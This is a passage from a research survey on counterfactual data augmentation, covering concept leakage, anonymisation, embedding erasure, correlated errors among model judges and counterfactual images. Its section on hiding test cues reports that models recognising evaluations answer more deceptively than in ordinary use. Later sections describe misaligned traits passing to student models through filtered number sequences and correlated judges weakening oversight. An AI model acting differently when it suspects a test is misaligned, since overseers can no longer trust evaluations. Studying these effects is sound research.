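For film reviews, the concept to remove is the original verdict. Kaushik and colleagues deleted the spans that their editors had changed and trained five classifiers on the remaining text. Three still did better than guessing on intact reviews. The Bi-LSTM scored 60.2%, and two classifiers that count words, naive Bayes and a support vector machine, scored 59.1% and 57.8%. BERT scored 49.2%, and a classifier built on ELMo, an earlier pretrained network, scored 50.3%.

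BERT and ELMo were probably guessing, although the researchers describe BERT as worse than guessing. With 488 test reviews, guessing would often score anywhere between 46% and 54%. The other three models probably picked up spurious features, such as genre words. Leaving these features in a label-flipping pair does no harm, because they appear under both labels, but leaving in a real opinion that the editor missed does.

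BERT was trained on reviews stripped of many of their opinion words and then tested on reviews full of them, so its score doesn't show that a pretrained model couldn't detect the leftovers. A direct test of leakage would have removed the edited spans from the test reviews too.

### Hiding personal attributes

Wang, Taft and colleagues tested rewrites of 32 synthetic texts, each of which allowed a language model to infer one attribute, such as age, occupation or birthplace. ChatGPT's rewrites blocked the inference for 50% of the texts. The 240 human participants blocked it in 28% of their attempts. Rescriber, a tool that detects explicit personal information, blocked it 24% of the time with placeholders and 12% with vaguer terms, counting only texts in which it detected anything. ChatGPT's result comes from one simple prompt, and with so few texts, its true rate could be anywhere from about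 a third to two thirds.

They also sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common and the least effective, blocking the inference in 37% of cases, compared with 67% for replacing a detail with something more general and 71% for adding ambiguity. The sample deliberately included many successes, so the rates are useful for comparing strategies but overstate how often rewrites succeed. In one text, a taxi driver mentions "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, which gives the same clue. ChatGPT changed it to "interacting with them", which blocked the inference.

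Some of the recorded failures may not be leaks at all. When Rescriber turned "my wife" into "a family member", the attacker still concluded that the author was married, on the grounds that people with families often are. It might have guessed the same without the text. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, correct for this with the score

d = max( 0, (p − π) / (1 − π) ),

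where π is the probability that the attacker gives the true value before reading the text, and p is the probability afterwards. If reading raises it from 50% to 80%, d is 0.6.

Duong and colleagues started with medical exam cases and court judgments from which other programs had already removed names and similar identifiers. They compared a language model's rewrites with those of SACC, their rule-based editor, which changes "he" to "they" and also edits doubtful cues. With GPT-4o-mini as the attacker, average leakage on the medical cases was about 0.84 before either edit, 0.635 after SACC and 0.609 after the language model's rewrite. For sex alone, the language model's rewrite leaked 0.039 more than SACC's. Neither difference was clear when Llama or Qwen was the attacker. In 10% of the medical cases and 17% of the judgments, the language model also altered placeholders it should have left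 alone.

Neither editor removed most of the leakage, and some of the remaining clues are not in obvious words. When the researchers masked every word on their list of terms for sex, relationships and occupations, GPT-4o-mini still gave the patient's true sex a high probability in 39% of the medical cases, presumably because some symptoms and conditions are more common in one sex.

The most relevant test for counterfactual pairs used an editor that replaced each sex cue with its opposite, such as "he" with "she", much as the early gender-swapping programs did. GPT-4o-mini then misidentified the patient's sex in 74% of cases, which made this the most private editor by the score above. But its AUROC was 0.18, which is as far from the chance level of 0.5 as 0.82 is. When Duong and colleagues described the swap in the prompt, the average probability GPT-4o-mini gave to the true sex rose from 0.25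 to 0.77. An attacker trained on labelled rewrites would learn the reversal without that description, and a student model might too. Duong and colleagues only prompted their attackers rather than training them, so their other figures may also understate the leakage.

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, took 8,992 letters for applicants to an American medical residency programme and used a word list, not a language model, to change every male term to its female counterpart. They trained classifiers to identify the applicant's gender, which reached up to 68% accuracy, slightly below the 69% they would have scored by always answering "male". Words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" were associated with women. Removing the most predictive words lowered macro-F1, which counts both genders equally, by at most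 2.7 points, and the researchers report that the classifiers still did better than chance.

The letters seem to reveal gender, but probably only weakly, at least to these older classifiers. In the invented hiring example, wording like this would probably have a small r, so swapping the pronouns would remove most of the bias.

A rewriter can also shift an attribute without hiding it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, classifiers predicted male authors slightly more often and Democrats much more often after language models had rewritten the texts. If every text's score shifts by the same amount, more predictions are wrong, but the texts keep their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

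### Hiding the signs of a test

Researchers who test assistants face a similar problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven versions of each of 371 role-playing prompts to make them look like real requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, then picked the most realistic version of each. The share of prompts that the probe classed as real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, so nearly three quarters still looked like tests to it. Because the same probe had chosen the versions, a different detector would probably have found more signs of a test.

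The rewritten prompts reduced deceptive answers by an average of 25 percentage points across six models. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the models no longer recognising a test, but the rewrites may have changed the task. In the paper's example, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague called Emily. In the rewrite, a user asks for advice on how to undermine her. A model could refuse the second request for reasons unrelated to suspecting a test.

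*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a similar experiment with rewritten system prompts and 35 open models. The models' AUROC at recognising tests fell by at most 0.10, and by more than 0.05 in only four models.

Telling a rewriter which concept to remove may help traces of it survive, because the instruction puts the concept in the rewriter's prompt. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word and asked each to write a story without mentioning or hinting at it. A reader model then saw two stories and had to choose the one whose writer had been given a particular word. No story contained its secret word, but for five of the seven writers the reader was right 64% to 79% of the time. In one story, written with the secret word "lighthouse", an old man climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

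When the researchers told the models to avoid every theme associated with the hidden word, most overcorrected. Claude Opus 4.6, asked to hide "patience", wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at ninety miles an hour. For this model, the reader now chose the right story only 25% of the time, so reversing its answers would have made it right 75% of the time. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because several models told the same few jokes for every word. A minimal edit also leaves a model little freedom, so it should leak less in this way than a story does, but Holtzman and West did not test rewriting.

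### What a linear probe misses

Some methods remove a concept from an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents a text or image, instead of from the text itself. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with the smallest average change that equalises the groups. For an embedding E with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the result is

E′ = E − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (E − μ).

Read from the right, the formula centres the embedding and rescales it so that every direction varies equally. P then keeps only the direction in which examples with the concept differ, on average, from examples without it. The formula converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original embedding. Both groups now have the same average embedding, so no linear classifier fitted to this data can do better than a constant guess. The guarantee doesn't cover new data or nonlinear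 classifiers.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". LEACE erased one attribute in each pair, and some attackers were also given the other, which was often correlated with the erased one. For those attackers, the AUROC compares only photographs with the same value of the attribute they were given.

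| Attacker after LEACE | Test images | Knows the other attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Those used to fit LEACE | No | 0.50 |
| Linear | New | No | 0.54–0.55 |
| Linear (one image model, CLIP) | New | Yes | 0.58 |
| Small neural network | New | No | 0.86–0.90 |
| Better of linear and neural network | New | Yes | 0.86–0.90 |

Most of the gap between 0.50 and 0.90 comes from the kind of attacker, so the last row doesn't show that knowing a correlated attribute undoes the erasure. The neural network did equally well without that knowledge, and the linear attacker gained little from it. The 0.50 isn't evidence of safety, because LEACE produces it by construction.

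Knowing a correlated attribute mattered more in hospital X-rays. He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from embeddings meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore guess the tube with an AUROC of

½ + ½ · | 0.88 − 0.11 | ≈ 0.89.

After LEACE, the embedding still revealed information beyond the diagnosis, which He and colleagues call conditional leakage. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker that knew the diagnosis scored 0.77, when it should have done no better than guessing. An attacker that saw only the embedding scored 0.80, and because this is below 0.89, someone looking only at that score might miss the leakage.

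As an extreme case, suppose two independent coin tosses decide whether the tube and the diagnosis are present, and an embedding records only whether exactly one of them is. The embedding alone gives no information about the tube, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work out whether the tube is present.

He and colleagues also prove that when the attribute and the diagnosis are correlated, erasing the attribute across all patients either makes linear classifiers lose the diagnosis as well or leaves some linear trace of the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. In the X-rays, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.91 to 0.73. A version that erases the tube separately within each diagnosis kept the AUROC at 0.87, with about the same conditional leakage.

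These figures come from image embeddings, and LEACE removed only a single direction from each. A rewriter can remove any words, so the figures don't estimate how much rewritten text leaks. They do bear on how to test pairs, because a rewrite may pass a weak attacker, or the attacker that helped to select it, and still leak to a student, which is usually a neural network. The student's training data also includes the label of every example, so an attacker should be tested within each label as well as across the whole dataset.

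*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) connects erasure with counterfactuals more directly by deriving erasure functions that each have a matching rule for moving an embedding to its counterfactual. Saillenfest uses these rules to generate counterfactual texts.

### Editing in rounds

One way to reduce the leftovers is to look for what still predicts the label after an edit and then edit again. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, do this for reviews that cover several things at once. A student might have to learn the rating for a beer's smell when beers that smell good usually taste good too. Their loop has four steps:

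1. Train a selector that picks the one sentence in each review that best predicts the smell rating.
2. Replace that sentence with one that the selector picked from a review with the opposite rating, and flip the label.
3. Add the new reviews to the originals and train another selector on both.
4. Repeat until further training no longer improves the selector.

The target is stated in mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let X₁ be the sentence about smell, X₂ the sentence about taste and Y the smell rating, and let Iₐ be the mutual information after adding the counterfactuals. A round succeeds if

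[ I(X₂; Y) − Iₐ(X₂; Y) ] − [ I(X₁; Y) − Iₐ(X₁; Y) ] > 0,

that is, if the taste sentence loses more information about the label than the smell sentence does.

In one of Plyler and Chi's simulations, the smell sentence agrees with the label 90% of the time and the taste sentence 85%, and the selector picks the wrong sentence in 27% of reviews. Their formulas imply that one round reduces the taste sentence's information about the label from 0.39 bits to 0.03. The wrong edits also reduce the smell sentence's information, from 0.53 bits to 0.26. The gap between the two widens by about 0.1 bits, so the next selector can tell the sentences apart more easily and makes fewer wrong edits. As the errors decrease, the smell sentence recovers towards 0.53 bits and the taste sentence approaches zero. If the first selector is wrong too often, the loop settles on taste instead.

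An earlier version, *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022), stopped after one round. The table shows how often the selected sentence was one that human annotators had marked as relevant, averaged over three runs. A language model wrote the headphone and restaurant reviews.

| Reviews and topic | No counterfactuals | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, smell | 56.0% | 77.8% | 93.6% |
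| Beer, appearance | 47.5% | 62.9% | 66.6% |
| Beer, palatability | 23.1% | 24.7% | 37.6% |
| Hotels, location | 71.0% | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Hotels, service | 66.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 55.8% | 53.9% | 56.0% |
| Headphones, connectivity | 50.3% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Restaurants, food | 54.6% | 51.5% | 57.4% |

Repeating the edit gave the best average every time and never took more than five rounds. The gain for smell is large and consistent, but the gains for palatability, cleanliness and restaurants could be chance, since results varied by 17 to 21 points between runs.

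Plyler and Chi measured whether the selector found the relevant sentence, not what an attacker could still recover. Their method assumes that the relevant sentence is the best predictor of the label from the start. It also swaps whole sentences between texts, which works for beer reviews but would often produce nonsense where sentences depend on one another.

A language model can make the repairs in context. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) describes feedback-guided adversarial anonymisation as the prevailing approach to anonymising text. In this method, an attacker model tries to infer the attribute from each draft, and its critique guides the next rewrite. For the Munich comment, the attacker could point to the executed monarch and the ornate halls, which ChatGPT left in on its single attempt. The rewrites may hide the attribute only from the attacker that guided them, so the final measurement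 needs a different attacker, trained on rewrites from the finished dataset.

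## Errors shared by the rewriter, the checker and the student

Filtering pairs has the same weakness as rewriting them against a single attacker. A checker can remove only the errors it detects, and a checker that resembles the rewriter may miss the errors the rewriter makes.

Suppose a rewriter produces 10,000 label-flipping pairs and 10% of them are bad, for instance because the rewritten text kept the original meaning. The checker keeps 95% of the good pairs and misses 20% of the bad ones. That leaves 8,550 good pairs and 200 bad ones, so 2.3% of the kept set is bad. If shared errors make the checker miss 70% of the bad pairs, 700 of them remain and the bad share is 7.6%. The checker then removes more good pairs (450) than bad ones (300).

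With b as the share of bad pairs at the start, m as the share of those that the checker misses, and k as the share of good pairs that it keeps, the result is

bad share after filtering = b·m / [ b·m + (1 − b)·k ].

The checker's approval multiplies the odds that a pair is good by k/m, where k is the share of good pairs it approves and m is the share of bad pairs it approves. With k at 0.95, the multiplier is 4.75 when the checker misses 20% of the bad pairs and 1.36 when it misses 70%. If the checker approves bad pairs as often as good ones, its approval doesn't change those odds, however often it agrees with the rewriter.

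The surviving errors are also less varied than the original ones. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 bad pairs have scattered faults, and the checker misses 10% of them. The other 200 involve changed quantities, a blind spot of both models, and the checker misses 60% of those. It still misses 200 bad pairs, but 120 of them are quantity errors, so the share of such errors has risen from a fifth to three fifths. Because those 120 wrong labels are all of the same kind, the student can learn a rule from them. A second checker with the same blind spot would remove most of the other 80 but might leave all 120 quantity errors.

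A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. A checker that keeps 80% of the good pairs and misses 30% of the bad ones judges 79% of all pairs correctly, compared with 88.5% for the checker that misses 70% of the bad ones. But only 4% of the pairs the less accurate checker keeps are bad, about half the share for the other checker.

### Which model should check the labels?

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, tested this choice directly. Five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families rewrote news stories from AG News, sentences from film reviews, and inference examples from SNLI. They used two prompting methods, FIZLE and FLARE, which both have the model find the words behind a label before it changes them. Other models then labelled the edits. The researchers compared four relations between the rewriter and the judge:

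- the same model, which labels its own edits;
- a model of another size from the same family;
- an independent model from another family, either as released or fine-tuned on the dataset in question;
- a distilled model, which has the rewriter's size and architecture but learned from the output of a stronger third model, DeepSeek-R1.

Ninety native English speakers labelled 1,350 edits, in samples of 45. The paper describes at least two labels per edit, but each person labelled 15 edits, which is enough for only one label per edit. The table shows the share of edits made by Llama 3 70B with FIZLE that changed the label, calculated from the published differences.

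| Judge | Relation to the rewriter | AG News | Film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 64% | 42% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | Same model | 63% | 86% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | Same family | 66% | 83% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Distilled | 61% | 84% | 82% |
| Phi-4 | Independent | 64% | 85% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | Independent | 53% | 74% | 70% |
| BERT | Independent, fine-tuned | 46% | 79% | 69% |
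| RoBERTa | Independent, fine-tuned | 43% | 79% | 63% |

For each kind of judge, the researchers divided how often its flip rate was closest to the human rate by how often it was furthest away. The ratio was 2.17 for independent models as released, 0.83 for distilled models and 0.54 for independent models fine-tuned on the dataset. The fine-tuned models were the worst match even though they were generally the most accurate at the original tasks. The paper gives no ratio for judges that are the same model or from the same family, so it doesn't settle whether a model can check its own edits. On AG News, Llama 3 70B checked its own edits about as well as Phi-4 did.

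The film review results are the most worrying for anyone who wants to filter pairs automatically. People thought fewer than half of the edits had changed the sentiment, while every model judge put the figure above 70%. With only 45 edits, the human rate could be off by about 14 points, but that is much less than the gap. Using a judge from another model family gave little protection here.

The SNLI results are harder to believe. People accepted every sampled edit from all five rewriters with both methods, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had discarded about 9% of their human-written SNLI data after workers checked the edits. Wang and colleagues suggest that inserted keywords swayed their participants. The instructions, which described the texts as "explanations", may also have confused people. Even the best judge's flip rate differed from the human rate by an average of 22.78 points, and the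 researchers conclude that filtering still needs people. Human error probably explains some of that gap. The comparison also covers only totals, so a judge could match the human rate while accepting the wrong edits.

One of Llama 3 70B's edits shows how a bad pair can pass. Asked to turn a baseball report into business news, the model had the pitcher Randy Johnson strike out "14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" but kept the 2-0 win over the New York Mets. The distilled judge mentioned the pitcher and the match in its reasoning, but still answered "business".

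The researchers also trained BERT students on 500 originals and their FIZLE rewrites, using each judge's labels for the rewrites. A student trained on the originals alone had 76.6% accuracy on ordinary AG News stories. Adding the rewrites raised this to between 77.4% and 88.1%, depending on the rewriter and the judge. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to between 78.0% and 87.5% on film reviews, and went from 56.2% to between 51.9% and 66.3% on SNLI. The students with rewrites had twice as much training data, which may account for some of the gains.

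Wang and colleagues argue that judges whose labels are closer to people's produce better students, but their results support this only weakly. For all five rewriters, the best labels on AG News came from fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa, and the same was true for four of the five on film reviews. The researchers suggest these judges helped because their architecture was similar to the student's. These judges had also learned from the dataset itself, and their labels may have passed some of that on to the student.

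On counterfactual news stories with human labels, the student trained without rewrites scored 30.7%, and every student trained on rewrites scored lower. Judges that matched people more closely tended to have more accurate students on these stories (rank correlation 0.41), but the correlation was weak on the other two datasets.

### How often models make the same mistake

Multiple-choice tests measure shared error more directly, because we can see whether two models that both miss a question chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

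Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would pick the same wrong option more often than by chance. An error in the answer key would also look like a shared mistake. But a tempting wrong answer causes the same problem for a filter, whatever makes it tempting.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture. When they used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

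Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Each model also gets wrong 55% of the questions the other gets wrong, instead of the 10% expected by chance. If a rewriter's bad edits came from the same misunderstandings, a checker with this much overlap would miss more than half of them.

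Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and does not account for how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a version that compares the probabilities the models give to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes by this measure, even when different companies had developed them.

Models from different families can still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the error consistency between a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Gemma model was 0.78, compared with 0.52 between two Qwen models of different sizes. In the same study, the smaller Qwen model audited verdicts proposed by the larger one. The errors in the approved verdicts resembled the auditor's own errors (0.62) more than those of the larger model (0.34). A dataset filtered by a checker may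 similarly take on the checker's mistakes.

Adding checkers helps less than their number suggests. If n judges are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

n / [ 1 + (n − 1)ρ ].

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-judge panel is equivalent to 2.0 to 2.4 independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model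 was right, but majority voting could not identify which one.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap between the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they checked work against lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the number of errors both models made divided by the number at least one made, two independent judges that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by 11%. So these judges may share more errors than chance would produce, but they differ enough for a second one to catch many of the first one's mistakes.

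### Judges that favour their relatives

A checker may also rate a text higher because it resembles the checker's own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a checker also favors a student trained on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each model's answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another.

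The researchers' score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the rates it gets from that teacher and the rival student's teacher. If its own teacher gives it 60% and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the excess is 20% relative to that average. The final score averages this excess over both students in a pair.

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that either judge was impartial, because two judges with the same tastes would both prefer the same student, and the score wouldn't show this preference.

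With GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a BERT classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features before judging cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the preference seems to come from style. When the teachers only chose between answers and the student learned from those choices by DPO, the score was 5.2%. A related model therefore probably passes on less of its preferences by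 checking answers than by writing them.

Goel and colleagues found a similar preference without any training. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to establish, because a model that gets a question wrong will often judge the same wrong answer to be correct, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates this effect from self-preference by testing whether a judge favours its own wrong answer more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own texts 1.09 points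 higher than other models' and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. The distinction matters little for filtering, because a checker that repeats the rewriter's mistake keeps the bad pair whether or not it favours its own writing.

### Traits that a filter cannot find

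A filter that catches every visible error may still let a teacher model's traits through. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to it. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed any output that referred to the trait and trained another copy of the same model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts that the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Computer code and mathematical reasoning also carried traits. Misaligned behaviour passed through number sequences too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

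The original subliminal learning effect mostly required the teacher and student to share a base model, and follow-ups have found that even then its strength varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5 7B, found it weaker in Gemma 3 4B, and found almost none in Ministral 8B. A simple classifier could barely distinguish numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones (AUROC 0.53), so a filter would have had little signal to use.

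*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes subliminal learning to the training method. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and its "rank" determines how complex a change those weights can make. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when all of the model's weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

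Gisler and colleagues ran the closest test to a rewritten pair. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, was told to love a particular animal and then paraphrased 1,000 supplied sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those at 0.95 or below, along with any that contained words related to the animal. For the two animals with the largest effects, a second judge rejected only about 2% of the remaining paraphrases.

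A student from the same base model then preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins increased the preference for dolphins nearly as much, by 18.1 points. The two judges had checked meaning, but the preference seems to have passed to the student through word choice.

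The teacher usually chooses fewer words in a counterfactual rewrite than in a paraphrase. If the rewriter changes five words in a 200-word review, a person wrote the other 195, so any hidden signal should be weaker. A loose revision of an assistant's answer is closer to a paraphrase. If the rewriter writes both answers in a DPO pair, a hidden trait should also largely cancel, as the rewriter's style does. These are inferences, since none of these studies tested minimal edits. The studies also deliberately gave the teacher a strong preference, which a developer's rewriter would not normally have.

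A checker might pass on a trait without writing anything. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a method that selects from existing preference pairs. For each pair, it measures how much a prompt s describing the trait raises a model's relative preference for the chosen answer:

w = [ log p(chosen | x, s) − log p(rejected | x, s) ] − [ log p(chosen | x) − log p(rejected | x) ].

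Training on the pairs with the highest values, adjusted for length, made students more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the prompt. This worked on four students unrelated to the selecting model, so a shared base model is not always necessary. But this selection was deliberate, and an ordinary checker that answers "keep" or "discard" gives a much coarser signal. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) also used a judge's word probabilities to pass on traits through its choices.

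Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained students on a judge's scores for the students' own text and detected a transfer in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were very small, and the researchers detected none with judges from another model family.

### What a different writer can correct

If the rewriter and the student make the same error, the pairs leave it uncorrected. A different rewriter makes errors of its own, but it may be right about some things that the student gets wrong.

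Goel and colleagues found evidence for this in experiments with labels rather than rewrites. They fine-tuned small models on 15 language tasks and used the small models' labels to train larger ones. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The gains were larger where the two models' errors differed more. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy.

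They also trained copies of the larger models on correct labels, to separate what the small models had taught the students from what the students could do anyway. When the small model was right and this copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. When the small model was wrong and the copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it had not simply copied the small model's mistakes. A student is probably less likely to learn scattered mistakes than a rewriter's consistent ones.

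Results from reward models and judges also suggest that the benefits of counterfactual pairs don't depend on a single writer. CROME kept part of its lead when Gemma replaced Gemini, and small judges improved after training on pairs that had passed a separate auditor. Neither result shows that Gemma or the auditor had different blind spots from the original writer.

Choosing a rewriter unlike the student also has a drawback, because the rewriter's style can set the better answers apart, as in CLAIR. Having the rewriter write both answers in each pair would reduce this problem while still letting its knowledge shape the difference between them.

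## Counterfactual images and what the image generator adds

A language model that changes "worst" to "wildest" can copy the rest of the review word for word. Most image generators can't copy the rest of a picture, because they redraw the whole picture for each prompt. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) gives the example of a caption about a small child lounging with a remote in his hand. If "remote" becomes "toy", Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, may also change the child's face, pose and clothes and the background.

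### How a generator makes a matching pair

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, a program adds random noise to real images, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. Alimisis, Mademlis and colleagues (2024), in *Advances in Diffusion Models for Image Data Augmentation*, give the noisy image at step t as

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

where x₀ is the original image, ε is the noise, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, using the network's predictions. A text prompt steers every step.

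Pictures generated from the same noise with two different prompts tend to have similar layouts, but even a one-word difference affects every generation step, so differences between the pictures build up. The Prompt-to-Prompt method limits these differences. As the network generates a picture, it computes an attention map for each word, which records how strongly each part of the picture depends on that word. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses the first picture's maps to generate the second, so the toy in the second picture appears where the remote was in the first.

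The program can share the maps for most of the steps or only a few. More sharing keeps the pictures more similar, but it can block a change that needs a new shape. The best amount varies by edit, so Le and colleagues made 100 pairs for each caption with different amounts of sharing and used a program to choose the best pair.

Another approach starts from a real photograph. A program marks the region to change, and the generator repaints only that region. Newer editors can also work from a photograph and a written instruction, with no region marked.

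| Method | What it holds fixed | What can drift |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise, two prompts | The rough layout | Faces, clothes, pose and background |
| Same noise and shared attention maps | The position and shape of most things | Colours and details; the requested change may also fail to appear |
| Repainting a masked region | Everything outside the mask | Anything inside the mask |
| Written instruction, no mask | Nothing is guaranteed | Anything, including the whole scene |

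### Two early datasets

Le and colleagues started from captions in MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. A language model suggested replacements for each noun, and filters kept those that changed the caption's meaning a little but not too much. To choose among the 100 image pairs, they used CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors so that a caption lies close to an image it fits. With E as the vector, the score was

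cosine of the angle between E(new caption) − E(old caption) and E(new image) − E(old image).

A high score means that the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. The final dataset has 17,410 pairs, or 34,820 images.

Annotators saw each image with both captions and chose the one that fitted better. They picked the right caption for 79% of the images made from original captions and 67% of those made from edited ones. The researchers suggest that the shared attention maps kept some edited images too close to the originals, which would be the same error as making too small an edit to a text.

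The pairs were still useful for training. The researchers trained CLIP on 13,928 examples, either all real or half real and half generated. On a test of matching photographs with captions, both training sets raised the average score from 84.1% to 89.1%. On six image recognition tests, the model trained on the mixture scored slightly higher than the one trained only on real examples, 79.5% against 78.9%. Removing the images that annotators had matched with the wrong caption made almost no difference.

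Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) extended the method from pairs to sets of up to 30 images in *SocialCounterfactuals*. Each set shows one occupation, and the people in it differ in two attributes chosen from race, gender and physical characteristics, with captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor". They generated 5.4 million images and kept 170,832, or about 3%. One filter removed sets in which CLIP could not detect the attributes well enough. In a sample of race and gender sets, the filter raised the share of images that fitted their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

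They used the sets to test search models for bias. A neutral query such as "a construction worker" should return each group about equally often, because the set contains each group equally often. For one group, the skew is

log( share of the top results / share expected ).

A group that makes up a quarter of the results instead of a twelfth has a skew of log 3, or about 1.1. All six models the researchers tested had substantial skews.

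### Repainting only the skin

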